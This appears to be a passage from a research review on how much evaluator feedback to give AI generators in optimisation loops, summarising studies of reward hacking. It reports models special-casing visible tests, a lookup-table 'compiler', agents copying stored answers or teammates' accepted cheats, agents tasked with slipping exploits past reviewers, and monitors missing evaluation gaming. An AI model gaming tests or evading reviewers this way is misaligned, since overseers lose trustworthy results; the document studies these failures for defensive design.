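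Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with repeated submissions and feedback on failures. Averaged over the models, repeated submissions raised success on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. The extra attempts, the extra information or both could have caused these modest increases, because no condition allowed repeated attempts with only a pass or fail result.

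Other changes had much larger effects. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the repair tasks, an option to stop and request human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, although it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. How much a model exploits the tests therefore depends heavily on how it interprets the task, as well as on the information it has about the tests.

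METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a larger but less controlled contrast. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the whole scoring function. The second set was also harder and used different software around the model, and METR lists both differences as possible explanations.

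Repeated attempts may also give a model time to find an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, and nearly always used it again after the first time. Some of that persistence may reflect differences between models, since a model that cheats once is more likely to be one that cheats often.

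Adding visible tests doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 large programs, including databases and compilers. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, rose by 25 points for a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The extra tests revealed more of the evaluation and made the visible tests a better measure of the goal, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

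In one run, a "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. It recognised each visible test program and returned an answer from a 2,900-line table. The agent got these answers by running the test programs through an existing compiler, so it needed to know the inputs but not the expected outputs. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search chose the table because of its higher visible score. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and more often the agent had built features that didn't work together.

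### Error messages compared with pass or fail

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether detailed feedback increases exploitation. The researchers had two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, repair faults in Python projects. A model wrote a repair, and another system used the same model to write a test from the description of the fault. If the repair failed that test, the model could revise it up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the project's real tests, which had stayed hidden.

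In the full version of the loop, the model could read the generated test and extra information, such as the line most likely to be at fault. A second version hid the test but kept the extra information. A third gave only a pass or fail result. The table covers the revised repairs that passed the generated test.

| Model | Feedback | Passed generated test | Also passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
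|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and extra information | 22 | 8 | 14 (64%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Extra information | 18 | 5 | 13 (72%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pass or fail | 14 | 6 | 8 (57%) |
| GPT-4o | Test and extra information | 22 | 9 | 13 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | Extra information | 17 | 5 | 12 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | Pass or fail | 16 | 5 | 11 (69%) |

Across both models, 27 of 44 apparent successes with full feedback failed the hidden tests (61%), compared with 19 of 30 with pass-or-fail feedback (63%). Full feedback produced more false successes but also more real ones, 17 compared with 11. On these figures, the details helped the models pass the visible test more often, but a pass was about as likely to mean a real repair with either kind of feedback.

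The samples are too small for a firm conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from 24 percentage points lower with full feedback to 21 points higher. The loop also allowed the models to change the generated test instead of the repair, though they mostly changed the repair.

Many of the failures probably didn't come from special-casing. A generated test may be incomplete or wrong, and a repair written to satisfy it can then fail the hidden tests. The revised repairs were also for faults that the model had failed to fix the first time, so those faults were probably harder than average. Among Claude's initial repairs that passed their generated tests without revision, only 22% failed the hidden ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such studies, concludes that the results support concern about reusing tests in this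 particular loop, but don't show that all test-guided revision makes repairs worse.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same kinds of feedback in a newer study but measures only success. Models had five attempts at each programming problem, and after each failed attempt they received either a pass-or-fail result or details of the failed tests. With only pass-or-fail results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems than it did in five independent attempts, apparently because it could diagnose the failures without the test details. The same feedback changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

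Withholding the details may therefore lower a strong model's performance less than a weak model's. But the same tests were used both to give feedback and to judge whether an attempt succeeded. A program that special-cased the failed tests would have counted as a success, so we can't tell from these results which kind of feedback leads to more exploitation.

### Verdicts that spread a cheat

A verdict without an explanation can encourage models to exploit tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test had a wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade special cases and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and many gave each agent a record of its teammates' earlier programs, labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible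 tests and "rejected" if not.

Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. In another experiment, Vaid kept the cheat and its "accepted" label but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision, and the rate fell from 96% to 68%. The changed verdict mattered, although the added line also mentioned a penalty for the teammate.

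The agents could read the cheating code as well as the verdict, and the code alone had a large effect. When Vaid removed the labels but kept a general sentence saying that programs are accepted if they pass the visible tests, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels. Even when a reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models tend to imitate the attempts in their prompts, including bad ones.

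Even with no code to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given the sentence about acceptance, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. The sentence describes the evaluation rather than judging an attempt, and it seems to have made passing the tests look like the real goal.

In one experiment that closely resembles the ordinary feedback loop, Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own work, and 72 of 84 agents cheated again. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record).

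The effect depends on the model. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Agents in every condition could also read and run the visible tests, so Vaid's experiments don't compare a bare verdict with itemised results. But they show that replacing an explanation with the word "accepted" may leave a strong incentive to repeat an exploit, especially if the prompt also contains the accepted code.

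## Choosing how much to tell the learner

The generator doesn't have to receive everything the evaluator produces. A test suite can record every input and output while the control program passes on a single word, and a judge can write a page of comments while the generator gets only the final score. The main options for what to pass on, from least to most revealing, are whether the attempt improved on the best so far, a rounded score, a score for each criterion, a critique, and the full execution trace.

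### Improved or not

One bit per attempt is about the least feedback that can still guide a search. Bertran and colleagues found that their research agents hardly overfitted when they received exact validation scores, and ran the same eight tasks again with one-bit feedback. The tasks ranged from predicting incomes in census data to training a small language model. Each run repeated four steps.

1. The agent, a Claude Opus model, edits a training script and trains a model on the training data.
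2. It submits the trained model to a separate program, which holds the validation examples.
3. The program compares the model's score with the best so far and replies only "improved" or "did not improve".
4. The agent keeps or reverts its change and tries something else.

Each condition had three runs on each dataset. Agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat agents given exact scores on held-out examples from all eight datasets. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in one-bit feedback.

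The experiment shows that one-bit feedback did little harm, but not that it prevented overfitting, because the agents with exact scores hadn't overfitted either. One-bit feedback does clearly provide a stronger guarantee. With 5,000 validation examples, the counting argument allows 50 exact scores to inflate the result by up to about 21 percentage points. For 50 one-bit replies with at most seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 points, and a sharper inequality lowers it to 2.5 for a classifier with 94% accuracy. The actual gaps on the five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

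The agents did overfit when they could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation result by any means. They trained their models on those examples, and no limit on scores could have prevented this. On some tasks the researchers also made overfitting easier. For one image classifier, they cut the validation set from 5,000 examples to 200 and mislabelled a tenth of the training and validation images. On three of the eight tasks, the researchers changed only the agents' instructions and their access to the validation examples.

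The same study tested a way to detect this kind of overfitting. A new agent receives the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, but no validation data. If its model falls more than 5% short of the original validation result, the original agent probably relied on the validation examples. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

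One-bit feedback may hurt performance much more on other tasks, because these agents had other ways to diagnose a failed attempt. They could read their own code and training logs, and they could set aside some of the labelled training data to score themselves exactly. The withheld score was only a small part of what they could find out. A model that revises an essay for a particular reader can't calculate the reader's verdict, so when told "did not improve", it can only guess why. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the word "incorrect" alone also helped far less than a critique.

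One-bit feedback also protects only the test cases, because a loop that keeps the best draft can still select for a judge's bad habit.

### From rounded scores to full traces

A rounded score also shows roughly how good an attempt is, but it protects test cases much less than one bit does. For 20 rounds on 100 cases, rounding the pass rate to the nearest 5% lowers the bound on inflation from 0.69 to 0.57, compared with 0.29 for one bit. Rounding also hides small gains from the generator. A rise from 81% to 82% looks like no change, although a difference of one case in 100 is often chance. No experiment seems to have compared rounded and exact scores with everything else fixed. Lumer and colleagues came closest when they limited the reward to three levels, but their optimiser still received the judges' reasons. Its gains transferred about as well as with the exact reward.

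Separate scores for each criterion probably explain part of the advantage of full feedback in the experiments by Lumer and colleagues. The scores don't reveal the test cases or the judge's reasons, but they do reveal the list of criteria, so the generator can see what the evaluator measures and infer what it doesn't.

A critique adds the reason an attempt lost points. It usually describes part of the evaluator's decision rule, even if it quotes no test cases. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents instructed to get an exploit past reviewers. The agents succeeded in 40.5% of 79 model–task pairs with detailed feedback and 20.3% with a generic rejection, though the detailed feedback also included the history of attempts.

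Lee and colleagues found that a full trace can help a strong coding agent far more than a summary does, but a full trace can also reveal the test cases. A small experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) shows how much this can affect test scores. It used a prompt optimiser to improve a model's instructions for deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law. With the original instructions, the model answered 44 of 64 test questions correctly. With the optimised instructions, it answered 47 correctly when the optimiser had not seen those questions, and 61 when the optimiser had received them as feedback. Each result comes from a single run, but the 14-question difference between the two optimised versions is probably too large to be chance.

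### Limiting exploitation without withholding detail

The designer can also keep detailed feedback and restrict how it affects the final choice. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Measure | What it limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Give critiques on training cases and select on unseen ones | Fitting to particular cases | Evaluator errors that affect every case |
| Use a final evaluator of a different kind from the critic | Errors specific to the critic | Errors that both evaluators make |
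| Comment on the task, not the scoring rule | Copying the judge's preferred wording | Whatever the score rewards by mistake |
| Stop when an independent check falls | Rounds that do more harm than good | Exploitation before the peak |

Wahi separated critiques from selection. The model that diagnosed failures saw only training cases, and the held-out cases produced only a pass rate. In the largest suite, with 81 training and 19 held-out cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to only two more cases passed, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

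Mitra and Mahmud provide more data on a weaker version of this safeguard, in which some of the feedback came from the questions used for selection. Over 17 runs that changed the prompt, average accuracy rose by 7.9 points on those questions and by 5.2 points on the test questions, so about a third of the gain didn't transfer.

They also tested whether more detailed feedback helped. In five of ten further runs, the optimiser received a report of which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. Each edit disrupted an average of 3.1 training answers with the report and 5.2 without it. Accuracy on the selection questions rose by 4.8 points with the report and 2.4 without it, but test accuracy fell by more than five points either way. The larger rise may reflect fitting to the selection questions, which the report covered, but the difference could also be due to chance.

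*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) uses separate tasks for feedback and final grading. Agents that improve other AI systems receive a score and full traces for every validation task. Each agent then chooses one system, which an independent program grades once on the test tasks without returning any feedback. An agent can still overfit to the validation tasks, but that can't inflate the final grade.

The choice of cases also matters. *STEVE* (2026), a method that accepts a new prompt only if it doesn't make results worse, reports that optimising on difficult examples alone lowers accuracy after several rounds. A critic that sees only failures could cause the same problem. *TextReg* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt can do well on unseen cases from the same source but badly on harder or slightly different tasks.

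A final evaluator of a different kind can catch errors that more cases would not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows formally that when a model is trained with an imperfect checker, everything the learner observes can be identical whether or not some of the rewarded answers are wrong. Only information from outside the loop can then reveal whether any are wrong. The analysis concerns weight updates, but the reasoning should also apply to feedback in a prompt.

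In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), a model listed the limitations of research papers, received a judge's critiques, and wrote a new list. With Llama 3 8B, precision rose by 8.18 points, but coverage of the known limitations fell by 12.62 points. The paper attributes the drop to the critiques, which kept the model refining its earlier points instead of finding new ones. This isn't clearly reward hacking, but a designer who relied on the judge instead of checking against the known limitations might have missed the drop.

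An outside check can be as simple as one test case with a wrong expected answer. One of Wahi's contract suites contained a faulty case that listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, an answer no sensible analysis would produce. When agents scored 47 out of 47, their pass on that case showed that they had found and copied the stored answers. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. They detect copied answers, but not an agent that flatters the judge. None of these studies ran the same loop with and without an independent final evaluator, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

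There is even less evidence for limiting critiques to the task. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents get three attempts at problems in biological data analysis, warns that any failure signal lets an agent search for an answer that passes instead of correcting its analysis. It proposes feedback that identifies the faulty step without showing what a passing answer looks like, but does not test this. For the median function, such feedback might be "the function mishandles lists of even length", without the failed input or the expected output of 1.5.

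The task can be hard to separate from the scoring rule. Wahi asks whether an instruction would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from a professional standard, but not if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases, even when the wording is identical. A program can't tell the two limits apart from the text alone, and a judge with a bad habit may not be able to either, because it may mistake the habit for a real standard.

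### Stopping in time

The best evidence for stopping early comes from *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice farmers based on a statistical model of yields on a Japanese farm. In each of ten further rounds, it looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code for more analyses, and revised the advice using the results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then scored every version from 1 to 7 without knowing which round it came from.

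| Version | Crop scientists | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.68 | 4.78 |
| Highest score | 4.91 (round 3) | 6.21 (round 4) |
| Round 10 | 2.64 | 5.18 |

The scientists rated the final version well below the original, while the language models still rated it above. But the models' scores peaked only one round later than the scientists' scores. A judge that is too generous can therefore still help decide when to stop, if its score falls at about the right time.

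The decline came after repeated revision had made the advice long and complicated. It wasn't reward hacking, because the loop used no judge's scores or critiques. The human scores were also imperfect, since the scientists gave later versions higher marks for considering costs even though the economic advice in them had no cost data behind it.

A stopping rule works only if the check stays independent of the feedback given to the generator. If the check's results go into the prompt, the generator can start to optimise for them too. Frequent expert checks are also expensive, and a noisy check can stop a loop that is still improving.

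### Using critiques to repair the evaluator

All these options treat the evaluator as fixed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) instead uses critiques to correct the evaluator, in a four-step procedure.

1. Train the generator on scores from a cheap grader, a language model about as capable as the generator.
2. Pause at intervals. In the versions that revise the grader's prompt, an expert scores a small sample, and training continues until the expert's scores fall.
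3. Have the expert write critiques of new attempts.
4. Use the critiques to improve the grader, either by revising its prompt or by fine-tuning its weights, and then continue training.

The generator receives only the grader's scores, not the critiques. It isn't an in-context learner, because the training changes its weights. Ye and Benton also used stronger models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert when Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert when Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment.

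The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the gain from training directly on the expert's scores.

| Use of the expert's critiques | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None, uncorrected grader | 8% | 39% |
| Revise the grader's prompt | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tune the grader | 80% to 100% | 100% |
| Revise the generator's prompt | 0% | 25% |

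Fine-tuning the grader worked best and needed 3 to 20 times fewer expert assessments than training directly on the expert's scores. Revising the grader's prompt helped with stories but not with research plans. In the last row, a prompt optimiser used the critiques to improve the generator's instructions, as in an ordinary in-context loop. This did worst on both tasks, below even the uncorrected grader. But it had far fewer expert assessments than the fine-tuned graders and changed no weights, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques are generally more useful to a grader than to a generator.

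In the story task, Ye and Benton trained one grader only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the version that achieved 100%. After every update, the generator over-optimised within 200 training steps, meaning that the grader's scores kept rising while the expert's fell. Graders that learned from critiques alone did as well as graders that learned from both critiques and scores, at about 80%.

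A detailed critique can help the generator improve its work, but it can also help the generator find the evaluator's errors. If the critique goes to the evaluator instead, more detail can reduce the number of errors available to exploit. Ye and Benton explicitly asked for the grader's blind spots in the prompt they used to write new grading instructions. The generator still has to learn from scores, though, which took hundreds of training steps in their experiments. A loop with 20 attempts is too short for that. A designer could instead repair the evaluator between runs and let the generator read critiques from the repaired version, but Ye and Benton didn't test this.

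The repairs also have limits. Once the generator had adapted to the grader, revising the prompts usually didn't restore the grader's original level of agreement with the expert. Repair can't remove a blind spot that the expert shares, and human experts may give less consistent feedback than the models that replaced them. The expert also spends much of their time supervising the process. In the prompt-based versions, most of the expert assessments were used to check for over-optimisation and choose between graders. The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

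### Critiques that people can read

Critiques can reveal an evaluator's flaws to its designer as well as to the generator. If a judge's critiques repeatedly recommend closing quotations, anyone who reads them can see the problem. With only the scores, both the designer and the generator would have to run experiments to find it. Withholding critiques from everyone could therefore leave the flaw in place for longer.

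Wahi gives two examples in which a written verdict exposed a bad judge. In the first, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the library's error handling as defensive. From the score alone, a reader might have concluded that the judge had missed the problem, but the comment showed that it had noticed the error handling and mistaken a fault for a strength. In the second, an agent correctly identified an illegal 36-month contract term as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. A human expert who read the verdict recognised the mistake.

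The text that a loop produces can be just as revealing. In an early prototype, Wahi's optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the program recorded a default of 3 for everything. This default happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected the empty rubric as the best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

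Readable critiques help a designer correct the judge only if someone reads them and the stated reasons are the real ones. The generator can act on a critique in its next attempt, perhaps days before a person looks at the log. Wahi found that judges that gave a score before their reasons tended to invent a justification for it. A designer who reads such a justification may try to fix a fault the judge doesn't have and miss the one it does.

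Models can do some of the reading, but not reliably. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested language models as monitors of AI research agents. Each monitor read the full record of an agent's work and had to identify the commands that gamed the evaluation, but every monitor missed many of them.

Critiques are worth writing because people can read them, but that isn't a reason to show them to the generator. A loop can store every critique for its designer and return only a score or a single bit to the generator. People can then check the judge's reasons without adding them to the prompt, but the generator can't learn from the text.
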